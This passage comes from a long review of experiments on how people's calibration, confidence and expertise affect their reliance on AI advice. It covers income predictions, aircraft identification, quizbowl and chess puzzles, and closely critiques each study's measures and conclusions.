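Suppose someone gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets six right, then gives ten with 60% confidence and gets nine right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.30 in both groups, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30. The person's average confidence and overall accuracy are both 75%, so comparing only those averages would miss the error.

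Like the measure used for the radiologists, this one does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Chance also inflates it when there are only 20 answers. A perfectly calibrated person who gives ten answers with 60% confidence and ten with 90% will have a calibration error of nearly 0.10 on average, because they will rarely get exactly six and nine right.

For single answers, Ma and colleagues used a simpler scheme that asks whether confidence and correctness match.

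| Confidence | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| high | right | matched |
| high | wrong | overconfident |
| low | right | underconfident |
| low | wrong | matched |

The labels depend on whether an answer turned out to be right, so even a calibrated person will have many mismatches. In these studies, the line between low and high confidence for the AI was 75%, and its confidence failed to match on seven of the 20 profiles because it got six right with low confidence and one wrong with high confidence. Similarly, someone who is 60% sure of each of ten answers and gets six right is perfectly calibrated, yet counts as underconfident on those six. To reduce mismatches much further, a person needs better discrimination, which calibration alone does not provide.

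### Poorly calibrated people made more errors

In the first study, 94 people worked through the 20 profiles with the AI's advice. Fifty of them also saw how confident the AI was. Nobody tried to change the participants' confidence.

Over-reliance here has the broader sense mentioned earlier, the share of wrong advice after which the final answer is wrong, whatever the person first answered. Under-reliance is likewise the share of right advice after which the final answer is wrong. People with higher calibration error had more of both, with correlations of 0.40 for under-reliance and 0.34 for over-reliance. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that better calibration could improve reliance, but noted that the correlation does not establish a cause.

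Differences in skill could produce both correlations. Two people might both be 80% confident in every answer and ignore the AI completely. One gets 15 of 20 right, for a calibration error of 0.05, and the other gets 11 right, for a calibration error of 0.25. If their mistakes fall evenly across the profiles, the more accurate person has under-reliance and over-reliance rates of 25%, and the less accurate person has rates of 45%. The person with the larger calibration error has higher rates of both, even though the two treat the advice identically.

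Taken together, the two reliance rates are really just final accuracy in another form. Since the AI was right on 15 profiles and wrong on five,

final error rate = 0.75 × under-reliance + 0.25 × over-reliance.

The correlations therefore show that poorly calibrated people ended up with more wrong answers, as most overconfident people would even without AI. Martin avoided this problem with the radiologists by analyzing calibration and unaided accuracy together. Less accurate radiologists tended to gain more from AI, and this tendency became stronger and statistically significant when the analysis accounted for calibration.

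*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a related result from a set-up in which a fixed rule gave the final decision to the person or the AI, whichever was more confident. The correlation between a person's calibration error and the pair's final accuracy was −0.43. Under such a rule, an overconfident person overrules the AI automatically, so poor calibration can do harm even if it doesn't affect how people treat advice. But people's own accuracy again affects both their calibration error and the pair's final accuracy.

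The first study also has a result that differences in skill between people cannot explain. Ma and colleagues looked only at profiles on which a participant and the AI initially disagreed. With only two possible answers, either the participant or the AI had to be right, so every final error means that the participant either kept a wrong answer or gave up a right one. The same participants made more of these errors when their confidence had not matched their correctness than when it had. One would expect this if people keep the answers they feel sure of and give up the ones they doubt.

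The profiles could still explain some of the difference, because a misleading profile might make people confident in a wrong answer and also make the AI's right answer look implausible. Even so, this result is better evidence than the correlations are that confidence in a single answer affects how people use advice.

Seeing the AI's confidence did not improve participants' calibration or accuracy. When they saw it, they showed more under-reliance and less over-reliance, perhaps because the percentages reminded them that the AI could be wrong.

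### Considering the opposite, betting and feedback

The second study compared three ways to improve calibration. Its 241 participants worked without an AI. They made ten warm-up predictions and then 20 more, for which Ma and colleagues assigned them to one of four groups.

Before rating their confidence, the 57 people who considered the opposite had to say which facts in the profile favoured the other answer and, if their own answer was wrong, what the most likely reason would be. This method resembles the "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and looks for the cause.

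Another 67 people bet up to ten coins on each prediction before rating their confidence. They started with 200 coins, worth one dollar in total, and did not see their balance until the end, because they could have used it to work out which predictions were right.

The 55 people in the feedback group first made 20 extra predictions. After each one, they saw the right answer and whether their confidence had been too high, too low or about right. They then got a summary comparing their average confidence with their accuracy, and a chart of how often they had been right at each level of confidence. The feedback stopped before the main 20 predictions. A control group of 62 people only made their predictions and rated their confidence.

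| Group | Accuracy compared with control | Calibration error compared with control | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | higher | lower | more complex and demanding |
| Betting | higher | no significant difference | no worse than control |
| Feedback | higher | lower | no worse than control |

Ma and colleagues suspect that people did not take the bets seriously because they had too little to lose. Ten coins were worth only five cents. The bets also gave people no reason to report their confidence carefully. A winning bet paid as many coins as a losing one cost, so anyone who was more than 50% sure of being right, whether 55% or 95%, should have staked all ten coins to earn the most on average.

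All three methods raised accuracy, including the two that never revealed a right answer. The researchers suggest that people thought harder. The higher accuracy makes the gains in calibration harder to interpret, because calibration can improve without any change in confidence. If people stay 80% confident while their accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, their calibration error falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Higher accuracy may not always have been enough, since the betting group became more accurate but not significantly better calibrated. But the difference between a significant gain in one group and a nonsignificant gain in another may be small. The shares of overconfident and underconfident answers did not change significantly in any group.

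People in the control group were the worst calibrated of the four groups, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the feedback group or those who considered the opposite did. The feedback may have made people more critical of their confidence by showing them how often it had been wrong.

### Feedback before working with the AI

Ma and colleagues chose feedback for the last study because it had improved calibration without making the task unpleasant. They randomly assigned 57 people to the feedback session and 60 to a group that only practised on a few demonstration profiles. Both groups then worked through 20 profiles with the AI, which always showed its confidence.

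| Measure | Feedback group compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Calibration error before advice | lower |
| Unaided accuracy | higher |
| Final accuracy | higher |
| Under-reliance | lower |
| Over-reliance | no significant difference |
| Accuracy after an initial disagreement | no significant difference |
| How often people switched to the AI's answer | no significant difference |
| Following whichever was more confident, person or AI | more often |
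| Errors where the AI's confidence matched its correctness | fewer |
| Errors where the AI's confidence was misleading | more |

In the first four rows, feedback improved people's calibration, and they rejected good advice less often and became more accurate. The researchers assigned the feedback at random, so it probably caused all three changes. Taken alone, these rows would seem to confirm the hypothesis, but it is less clear whether the feedback worked by correcting confidence.

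The feedback group was right on 78% of the profiles before seeing any advice, compared with 75% for the AI. The advice did not significantly raise their accuracy, so most of their advantage in final accuracy must have existed before they saw it. Better accuracy without advice can also lower the under-reliance rate, because people who make fewer mistakes alone have a lower rate even if they ignore the AI.

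Ma and colleagues knew about this weakness, so they also measured accuracy in cases where people initially disagreed with the AI, which they describe as less dependent on what people can do alone. This measure still partly depends on unaided accuracy. Someone who gets 70% right alone, makes errors unrelated to the AI's and always keeps their own answer will be right in about 44% of disagreements. At 78% unaided accuracy, the figure is about 54%. The measure should therefore have improved a little even if the feedback had only taught people about incomes, but it showed no significant difference.

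Reliance had little room to change in any case. A person who is 78% accurate, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, disagrees with it on about seven of 20 profiles. Participants in the feedback group switched in 27% of disagreements, or about two profiles each. Over-reliance was even harder to measure because each person received only five pieces of wrong advice, so one answer changed their score by 20 percentage points.

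### What better skill cannot explain

The errors in the last row of the table are the most informative result. On 13 profiles, the AI was either right and confident or wrong and unsure, so its confidence was a good guide. Its confidence was misleading on the other seven. The feedback group made fewer errors on the 13 profiles and more on the seven. If feedback had only made people better at predicting incomes, they should have made fewer errors on both sets.

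The pattern makes sense if people compared their own confidence with the AI's and followed whichever answer had the higher confidence. Six of the seven misleading cases were profiles on which the AI was right but unsure, and a person who was more confident than the AI would have kept their wrong answer. The overall fall in under-reliance therefore probably came from the nine profiles on which the AI was right and confident. The feedback seems to have made people more willing to accept good advice when the AI was confident, and less willing when it was unsure.

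When participants and the AI disagreed, the feedback group was also more likely to follow whichever of the two was more confident. On its own, this result would be weaker evidence, because people who keep most of their answers will also follow the more confident side more often if their confidence rises above the AI's in more cases. Together with the errors, though, it suggests that the feedback changed how people used advice, even if it did not clearly improve their decisions in disagreements.

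It is unclear which part of the feedback caused this. The session gave people 20 more practice profiles with the right answers, as well as the labels and charts about their confidence. A control group given the same profiles and answers, but no feedback about confidence, would have separated the effect of learning the task from the effect of correcting confidence.

Ma and colleagues attribute the rise in final accuracy to a combination of better unaided answers, better calibrated confidence and more sensible use of the AI. They caution that the feedback improved calibration only modestly, that poor calibration is one of many causes of poor reliance, and that people may also need help interpreting the AI's confidence. They advise designers to check that the AI is well calibrated before training users to compare their confidence with the AI's. This kind of feedback also requires past cases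 with known answers, which may not exist in every job.

Their argument that the benefits should outweigh the harm depends on the AI being well calibrated, because such an AI will inform people more often than it misleads them. In this study, the ratio was 13 to 7. With an AI that is often confident and wrong, the same training could make people's decisions worse.

### The same feedback with little effect

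In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) used the same feedback and a similar set of profiles, and found no sign that people were better calibrated afterwards. They also hoped to identify people who were already well calibrated, so that an AI could treat them differently.

In Cau and Spano's first study, 128 people each made 20 income predictions without AI and received feedback after every prediction. Their average accuracy was about 61%. Cau and Spano chose to count people as well calibrated if their average confidence was within five percentage points of their accuracy. Of the 128 people, 116 were overconfident, 11 were well calibrated and one was underconfident.

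A band of five points in either direction is very narrow for a test with 20 questions. A person who has a 60% chance of getting each answer right, and always reports 60% confidence, will land inside it only when they get 11, 12 or 13 right, which happens about half the time. The rest of the time, this perfectly calibrated person will count as overconfident or underconfident. But luck would make about as many people look underconfident as overconfident, so the lopsided result means that most participants really were too sure of themselves on this task.

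In the second study, 159 people made the same 20 predictions with feedback. They also received the summary charts and a verdict on whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Cau and Spano then divided them into three groups of 53 for another 20 predictions. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's advice after answering, and the third received help tailored to their calibration. The AI was again right on 15 of the 20 profiles.

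| Group | Accuracy during feedback | Accuracy afterwards | Calibration error during feedback | Calibration error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62.3% | 60.4% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| AI advice after own answer | 62.9% | 70.3% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Tailored AI help | 60.7% | 67.1% | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The people who worked alone did not improve in accuracy or calibration. Forty-two of the 53 had been overconfident during the feedback, and 44 were overconfident afterwards. Cau and Spano conclude that making people aware of their miscalibration is not enough to correct it.

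This does not flatly contradict Ma and colleagues, who compared people who had received feedback with people who had not. Cau and Spano gave everyone feedback and compared later answers with those given while the feedback was under way, so any quick improvement during the first few profiles would have raised the baseline. But their participants' unaided accuracy was about 60%, far below the 78% that Ma and colleagues' feedback group had reached, so the training did not have the same result in both studies.

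The choice of profiles may be part of the reason. Cau and Spano used equal numbers of people earning above and below $50,000, but about three-quarters of the people in the income records earned less than that. Ma and colleagues write that they tried to stay faithful to the data when choosing their profiles. If their 20 profiles had similar proportions, participants could have learned from the feedback that "below $50,000" was usually right, and become more accurate without understanding their own limits any better. Learning this would not have helped with Cau and Spano's balanced set. This explanation is speculative and does not account for the gains among people who considered the opposite or placed bets, since they saw no answers.

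Both groups with AI became more accurate. Their calibration also improved after the feedback, but mostly not because they judged themselves better. In the group that saw advice after answering, average calibration error was 0.16 for the first answers and 0.09 for the final ones. The AI was well calibrated, so people who adopted its answers and confidence automatically looked better calibrated.

Participants in this group switched to the AI's answer in 59% of disagreements, more than twice as often as the feedback group in the earlier experiment. Being told they were overconfident may have led them to defer, or they may have found the profiles hard. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because everyone who used the AI had received feedback first.

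The 49 people in this group whom Cau and Spano had classed as overconfident would have done better still by accepting all of the AI's advice. Their under-reliance was 11% and their over-reliance was 86%, so on average they rejected about 1.7 of the 15 correct pieces of advice and 0.7 of the five wrong ones. When they overruled the AI, they were wrong about 70% of the time.

### Tailored help and thinking styles

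The tailored system chose how to present advice by comparing each person's confidence and accuracy with the AI's. For example, if people were overconfident and less accurate than the AI, the system showed them the AI's answer immediately when the AI was confident, to encourage them to anchor on it. For well-calibrated people, the system combined their decisions with the AI's by choosing whichever answer had the higher confidence.

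Of the 53 participants, 46 were overconfident, more confident than the AI, and no more accurate than it, so they all received the same kind of help. The study therefore tested one way of showing advice to overconfident people more than it tested tailoring. The group's results did not differ significantly from those of people who always answered first.

Cau and Spano also measured two thinking styles with short questionnaires. Need for cognition is the enjoyment of effortful thinking. Actively open-minded thinking is the tendency to look for evidence against one's own view and to take other people's opinions seriously. They split participants at the median of each scale.

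In the first study, neither style significantly affected accuracy or calibration. In the second, people with a higher need for cognition rated their overall accuracy higher but were not more accurate. Cau and Spano call this the Dunning–Kruger effect, but it is a different finding, because the higher and lower groups scored about the same.

The more open-minded participants were more accurate in the main task, though only just significantly (*p* = 0.047 after correction for multiple tests). When given AI advice, they agreed with it more often and under-relied on it less. They also tended towards more over-reliance (*p* = 0.053). This looks like a general readiness to accept advice, which helps when the AI is more accurate than the person. Open-mindedness was not clearly linked to better calibration, so open-minded people may use advice differently for reasons that have little to do with how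 they judge their own accuracy.

### Changing confidence without teaching the task

Later researchers have looked for other ways to adjust people's confidence. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 121 people to read short summaries of company earnings calls and predict whether the share price would rise or fall. When participants disagreed with the AI, they adopted its prediction 23% of the time if they had been confident and 42% of the time if they had not. This gap was somewhat smaller when the researchers had described the AI as 80% accurate (30% and 45%) than when they had described it as 51% accurate (16% and 40%).

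Takayanagi and colleagues say that shaping confidence could improve the performance of people working with AI by nearly 50%. They did not train anyone, but calculated this figure by assuming that confident people would accept advice as often as unconfident people do, or the reverse. Their scenario lowers confidence when the AI is right and raises it when the AI is wrong, which requires knowing in advance whether the AI is right. Without that knowledge, making people less confident would lead them to accept more incorrect advice as well as more correct advice.

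People can also change how they use AI without learning how accurate they are. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had people practise fractions with a chatbot that gave full solutions only on request. Some participants received regular messages about how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. Their odds of requesting a full solution were about half those of people without the messages, and they did better on a later test without AI. The messages were about their use of the chatbot, not their accuracy, so a fall in reliance after feedback does not by itself show that people's view of their own ability caused it.

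An experiment from November 2026 comes closer to changing confidence alone. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people without medical training judged the probability that a white blood cell in an image was cancerous. They made 100 judgments with feedback on the right answer, then another 100 in which they saw an AI's judgment after each of their own. Finally, they judged new images with no feedback and no AI.

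Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, which was about 94% accurate, but each group saw them in a different form. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than four-fifths of the images. A third saw only the name of the predicted cell type, without a probability.

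Only the group with the cautious AI became better calibrated. Its calibration error, measured here as an average squared gap, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' error barely changed. Accuracy rose by roughly three or four percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. Learning the task therefore cannot explain why only one group's calibration improved, whereas the income studies could not rule out learning as an explanation.

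Participants who had seen the cautious AI improved by becoming less certain overall. They gave fewer extreme probabilities but did not become better than the others at telling which images deserved more confidence. Such training might help overconfident people accept advice from an AI much more accurate than they are, but it would give them little help in deciding which of its answers to reject.

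Nobody has yet tested this, because participants made their final judgments without advice. Researchers could test it by giving all three groups the same AI advice on more images, then checking whether the people who had become less certain accepted more of it and whether the advice they accepted was right.

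## Experts and self-declared experts who discount AI advice

The income studies recruited ordinary people rather than experts. People who are good at a task, or think they are, have more reason to trust their own answers and discount an AI's advice, giving it less weight than other people do. This is sensible for some of them because they are more accurate than the AI. Researchers therefore cannot call the discounting a mistake unless they know how accurate the person is without the AI.

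The kind of expertise a study measures also matters. People can claim to know a task well, be good at it, or know a lot about AI, and one doesn't imply the others. For example, a doctor can be excellent at reading X-rays without knowing how a neural network works.

### Claimed familiarity with a restaurant game

Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, studied claimed expertise with a game in which three people repeatedly eat out together and split the bill equally. In each round, each player orders a hotdog or a lobster. The lobster is better but costs more, and the other two diners pay two-thirds of its price. Each player's points depend on what all three order.

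| Other diners who order a hotdog | Points for ordering a hotdog | Points for ordering a lobster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.00 | 24.00 |
| 1 | 12.00 | 17.14 |
| 0 | 8.57 | 13.33 |

Lobster earned more in any single round, but the other two diners, played by the computer, tended to copy the participant's previous order. A participant who always ordered lobster could end up with 13.33 points a round, when they would have earned 20 if all three diners had ordered hotdogs. The best order depended on how reliably the others copied, which participants had to work out. Each person played three games of 55 to 60 rounds. Lobster was the better choice in the first and third games, and hotdog in the second.

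An AI adviser called the Dining Guru estimated the copying rates and recommended a dish, but only if the participant moved the mouse over it. Before playing, the 529 participants rated how familiar they were with this game and with similar ones. After training, they took an 11-question test on the rules and the best choices in given situations.

In this study, people who claimed more familiarity did worse on the test, by about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of claimed familiarity. They also followed the Guru less (by 0.29 standard deviations), yet said afterwards that they trusted it more (by 0.24). Test scores had no direct relation to how often people followed the advice.

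Schaffer and colleagues suggest that the self-declared experts may have praised the Guru out of politeness, or may have thought it was good but that they were better. The second explanation fits the rule that people follow whichever source they believe is more accurate. But the researchers asked about familiarity, not expected performance, so they could not check whether these people thought they would beat the Guru.

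Careless answering could also produce the whole pattern. Someone who agrees with whatever statement appears will report high familiarity and high trust, learn little from the training, and not bother to consult an adviser. The researchers removed people who gave the same answer to every question but kept other inattentive participants.

The measure of reliance also differs from under-reliance as defined earlier. Schaffer and colleagues counted the rounds in which a person's order matched the Guru's last recommendation, and the average was 33%. With only two dishes, someone who ordered at random would match half of the recommendations they saw, so the low average must come largely from rounds in which people had not asked for advice. Those who claimed more familiarity consulted the Guru less often, so in many rounds they were playing without advice rather than rejecting it.

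Schaffer and colleagues did not measure participants' accuracy without the Guru, because it was available throughout. Participants made the best choice in 59% of rounds. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of the Guru, which recommended the best choice 78%, 68% or 60% of the time. If the advice helped those who used it, participants' average without it would probably have been no higher than 59%. Ignoring the two better versions was therefore probably a mistake for the average participant, but ignoring the worst one lowered accuracy very little. It is harder to judge whether ignoring the Guru was a mistake for the self-declared experts. They made slightly fewer good choices than others, but the relation was weak (−0.10) and partly reflects how little they used the Guru.

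Half of the participants also saw an explanation, a bar chart of the points each dish was likely to earn. Among the quarter of people who claimed the least familiarity, the chart raised the share of rounds in which they followed the Guru from about 30% to 40%. It had no detectable effect on anyone else's reliance. The chart made the quarter who claimed the most familiarity worse at estimating how the other diners were behaving, perhaps because it gave them too much to look at. The estate agents described earlier thought less of themselves after seeing an explanation, which doesn't seem to have happened here. However, the bar chart explained the recommendation for one round, not how the AI worked in general.

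### Professionals who make forecasts for a living

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared lay people with national security professionals who make forecasts regularly. Their earlier experiments had shown that lay people often prefer advice from an algorithm. In one, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but half believed that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

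weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 183 pounds, is advised 163, and then guesses 173 has moved halfway toward the advice, which is a weight on advice of 50%. The average weight was 45% for advice from the algorithm and 30% for advice from other people.

In the experiment with professionals, 301 lay people and 70 national security experts guessed a weight and made forecasts. The experts relied less on the algorithm's advice than the lay people did, and this made the experts' answers less accurate.

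This procedure does measure unaided accuracy, because people give a first estimate before they see any advice. Even good judges can lose accuracy by discounting the advice. In the weight question, the man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, and the advice was off by one pound. Someone who first guesses 174 and moves 30% of the way toward the advice ends at about 171, still seven pounds too high. Only someone whose first guess was within a pound of the truth could do as well by ignoring the advice as by adopting it.

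Discounting the advice therefore made the professionals less accurate, but it may have been reasonable. They were told almost nothing about how the algorithm worked or how accurate it was. An experienced forecaster might sensibly give little weight to an unexplained number, even though this reduces accuracy when the number happens to be nearly perfect.

It is also unclear whether the professionals overrated themselves. The researchers selected them for their experience, which shows neither how skilled they were nor how skilled they thought they were, and security work gives no obvious practice in guessing weights. Logg and colleagues point out that people also discount advice from other people. After getting advice from one randomly chosen person, people would generally do best to average the two estimates, moving 50% of the way toward the advice, but in earlier research they moved only 30%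 to 35%. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice little weight may distrust algorithms or may prefer their own judgment to anyone else's.

### Knowing a little about AI

Knowledge of AI may affect reliance differently than skill at the task does. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, later published in *International Studies Quarterly*) with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

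Participants began with five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most of these ten rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as thoroughly tested or as still in testing.

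To measure people's background in AI, Horowitz and Kahn combined two quiz questions about AI with reports of how much people had heard about it, whether they could program, and which AI applications they had used. The quiz was so hard that only 25 people got full marks. The table shows how often the researchers' statistical model predicts people will change their answer after the AI's recommendation.

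| Measure | Lowest level | Peak, at a middling level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These rates include cases where the recommendation matched the person's first answer, so the person had no reason to change it. In cases of disagreement alone, the rates would be about twice as high.

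Horowitz and Kahn call this rise and fall a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect. They argue that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, while people who know a little think they understand it and trust it too much. People who know a lot also know its limits and rely on it about as much as they should.

Overrating one's understanding of AI differs from overrating one's own accuracy at a task, which is what He and colleagues meant by the Dunning–Kruger effect in their experiment with logic questions. People who overrate their skill at spotting enemy aircraft should reject too much AI advice, whereas people who overrate their understanding of AI should accept too much. Horowitz and Kahn also inferred the overconfidence from the shape of the curve. They did not ask people how well they thought they understood AI and compare the answers with what they knew, which a test of the Dunning–Kruger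 pattern would require.

The curve alone doesn't show who relied on the AI appropriately, either. The researchers randomly made half of the recommendations right and half wrong, so on a question with two possible answers, the advice was no better than a coin toss. Participants did not know this. The average participant got 53% of the practice aircraft right, so following or ignoring the advice would have made little difference to their accuracy. People with the strongest background in AI also switched less than those with the weakest (16% against 20%), so treating a low rate of switching as a sign of aversion to AI would imply that the most knowledgeable people were the most averse.

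Horowitz and Kahn provide better evidence in an analysis of whether each switch was right. Among people with low practice scores, about 50% of switches to the AI's answer corrected a mistake for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot. The rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This suggests that knowing about AI may help people choose which of its recommendations to follow. An experiment with ChatGPT, discussed later, tests whether it also helps them judge their own accuracy.

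Unlike Schaffer and colleagues, Horowitz and Kahn measured unaided accuracy, both in the practice rounds and in participants' first answers. They call the practice score "self-confidence", although participants never rated their confidence. Participants learned after every practice round whether they had been right, so the score is closer to a measure of skill that they knew about. Those who got all five practice aircraft right changed their answer after 18% of the AI's recommendations, and those who got none right did so after more than 25%. Better performers thus discounted advice more, as they should have, and this can be explained without assuming that they overrated themselves.

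### Cadets with more skill at the same task

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, and the others got 52% right. The cadets also had a stronger background in AI.

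Kahn and colleagues modeled how often people switched to the wrong answer in the easier rounds where the AI was wrong. After adjusting for practice scores, background in AI and other differences, they estimated that cadets would switch 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%. Only people who start with the right answer can be misled in this way, so if the cadets were also more accurate in these rounds, they switched less often despite having more chances to do so.

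It is not clear why. Neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for each person's group. They suspect that military training helped, but the cadets also took part three years later than the public, and many members of the public came from other countries.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did (44.4% versus 45.1%), which would mean that greater skill did not make them discount good advice more. But these figures seem to include many rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer, so there was nothing to reject. Kahn and colleagues write that they included only advice that contradicted the first answer, yet they counted 516 rounds for the cadets. That is close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, which was about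 524, since each cadet played five easier rounds and on average four in nine of these came with AI advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of them.

If the count does include nearly every round with AI advice, a cadet who answered correctly, received correct advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice. The rate would then be close to 50% for any group that seldom switched answers, whatever its skill. The count of people who followed wrong advice does not have this problem, because each of them had to change an answer.

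### Quiz players who knew when they did not know

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied real experts at quizbowl, a team quiz on academic subjects. They ran two tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before playing, each team picked two AI teammates from 16 systems built by other participants.

On bonus questions, the players first agreed on an answer. They then saw each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation before deciding on a final answer, so their accuracy with and without advice can be compared on the same questions. The players were right 42.8% of the time without advice and 81.7% of the time with it. An AI picked at random from the two was right 59.4% of the time. Always choosing the right AI when the two disagreed would have given 77.6%, so the players got some questions right that both AIs got wrong. In the photograph experiments,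 by contrast, people who could delegate did no better than the AI alone.

Gor and colleagues found that when the players were wrong and at least one AI had produced the right answer, the players kept their own answer 3.9% of the time. When the players had been right, they switched to an AI's wrong answer 1.7% of the time. Both rates depended heavily on how sure the players had been.

| Players' first answer | Missed chances to be helped | Right answers given up |
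|---|---|---|
| All | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Confident | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| Unsure | 1.1% | 8.8% |

More than four-fifths of the chances to be helped arose when players were unsure or had no answer. Someone with no answer loses nothing by taking the AI's, so the overall figure of 3.9% is a poor measure of how experts treat advice that contradicts them, and the 16.9% is more informative. Even so, these players accepted far more good advice than the overestimators in the experiment with logic questions, who turned most of it down. One likely reason is that people can often recognise the answer to a quiz question they could not recall, whereas recognising the right answer to a logic question takes much the same reasoning as finding it.

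Besides confidence, agreement with an AI seems to have made players stick with wrong answers. In 31 cases, the players were wrong, one AI gave the same wrong answer and the other gave the right one. The players missed 20 of these chances to correct themselves (64.5%), about half of all the chances they missed. Agreement also protected right answers, which players gave up only 0.5% of the time when at least one AI agreed, compared with 12.9% when neither did.

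Gor and colleagues make claims about the effect of team strength that are hard to reconcile. Their comparison of nine teams shows no clear relation between skill at the quiz and skill at using AI. Middling teams had the best balance, while at least one strong team missed more chances to benefit from the AI and at least one weak team was misled more often. Elsewhere they write that strong teams are particularly likely to keep a wrong answer that an AI has confirmed, because expertise makes them overconfident. They also write that highly skilled players were better than less skilled ones at judging when to trust the AI.

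There are too few errors to settle the matter. Going by the percentages, teams missed about 39 chances and were misled about 11 times across both tournaments, or roughly four missed chances and one misleading case per team. A single bad evening could move a team from one end of the ranking to the other. The order in which teams chose their AIs also favoured weaker teams, so strong and weak teams did not always receive equally good advice.

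The tournaments also had questions that went to the first player or AI to press a buzzer, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from buzzing, which meant discounting the AI before seeing its answer. This was often sensible, because 29.4% of the AIs' buzzes were wrong, compared with 20.0% of the humans'. Gor and colleagues estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have if they had never muted their AIs. The other team, a strong one, muted its AIs too readily and missed points the AIs could have won.

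## Self-doubt and the acceptance of wrong AI advice

Experts who discount an AI's advice may reject answers that are better than their own. According to the hypothesis, people can also make the opposite mistake, underrating their own accuracy and so following an AI that is less accurate than they are. In the experiment with logic questions, the people who underestimated their scores had the best results, which counts against this idea. Other studies find that people give up an answer more readily when they have little confidence in it, but most of these studies cannot show that this confidence was too low.

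### When self-doubt is a mistake

Suppose two people each answer 100 two-option questions and are 55% sure of each answer. The first gets 55 right, so the doubt is justified. The second gets 85 right and is therefore badly underconfident. Both then follow an AI that gets 70 right and whose errors are unrelated to theirs.

| | Right alone | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Right after following the AI |
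|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified doubt | 55 | 16.5 | 31.5 | 70 |
| Mistaken doubt | 85 | 25.5 | 10.5 | 70 |

Following the AI helps the first person and harms the second. Yet both have an over-reliance rate of 100%, because each gives up every correct answer that the AI contradicts. So a high over-reliance rate doesn't show that people underrate themselves.

A single right answer held with low confidence isn't evidence of underconfidence either, since the first person has 55 such answers. Researchers have to show that the answers people doubt are right more often than they expect. The doubt does harm only if the AI is also less likely than the person to be right when the two disagree.

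The simulation in *AI-supported clinical decision-making* seems to suggest the opposite, because skilled but unsure agents gained the most from AI support. But without AI, these agents chose correctly between two options only about a third of the time, which is worse than chance. The simulation was evidently built so that doubt leads to poor decisions even without bad advice, and it involved no people.

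### Chess puzzles and misplaced blame

*Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 100 people solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final move. They then learned whether it was good and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. For some participants, the AI's suggestions were right 80% of the time at first and 20% later. For the others, the order was reversed.

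*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, by Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, reports as its main result that whether people accepted the AI's move depended mainly on their confidence in themselves and much less on their confidence in the AI. The less confident they were in themselves, the more readily they accepted its moves.

When the AI got worse, people also lost confidence in themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues explain in *As Confidence Aligns* that bad suggestions led to more wrong final moves, and the negative feedback on those moves lowered people's self-confidence. Suppose a player finds the right move, switches to a bad suggestion and then learns that the final move was wrong. The player ought to trust the AI less, but may instead conclude that they are bad at chess, because the feedback covers only the final move and doesn't show that their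 first choice was right.

This could create a vicious circle, in which bad advice lowers people's self-confidence and lower self-confidence makes them accept more bad advice. The chess experiment supports both links, but the summaries don't show how much harm they did together. Some of the drop in confidence may also have been accurate. A player who takes the question about self-confidence to mean "how well am I doing with this AI?" should give a lower rating when the AI gets worse.

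### Does low confidence lead people to take worse advice?

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, found no such role for self-confidence. In their experiment, 80 students in Tel Aviv played quality inspectors, passing or rejecting products based on the length of bars in a picture. The researchers set the difficulty so that people working alone would get about 80% right. Half the students then worked with an aid that was right 90% of the time, and the other half with one that was right 70% of the time.

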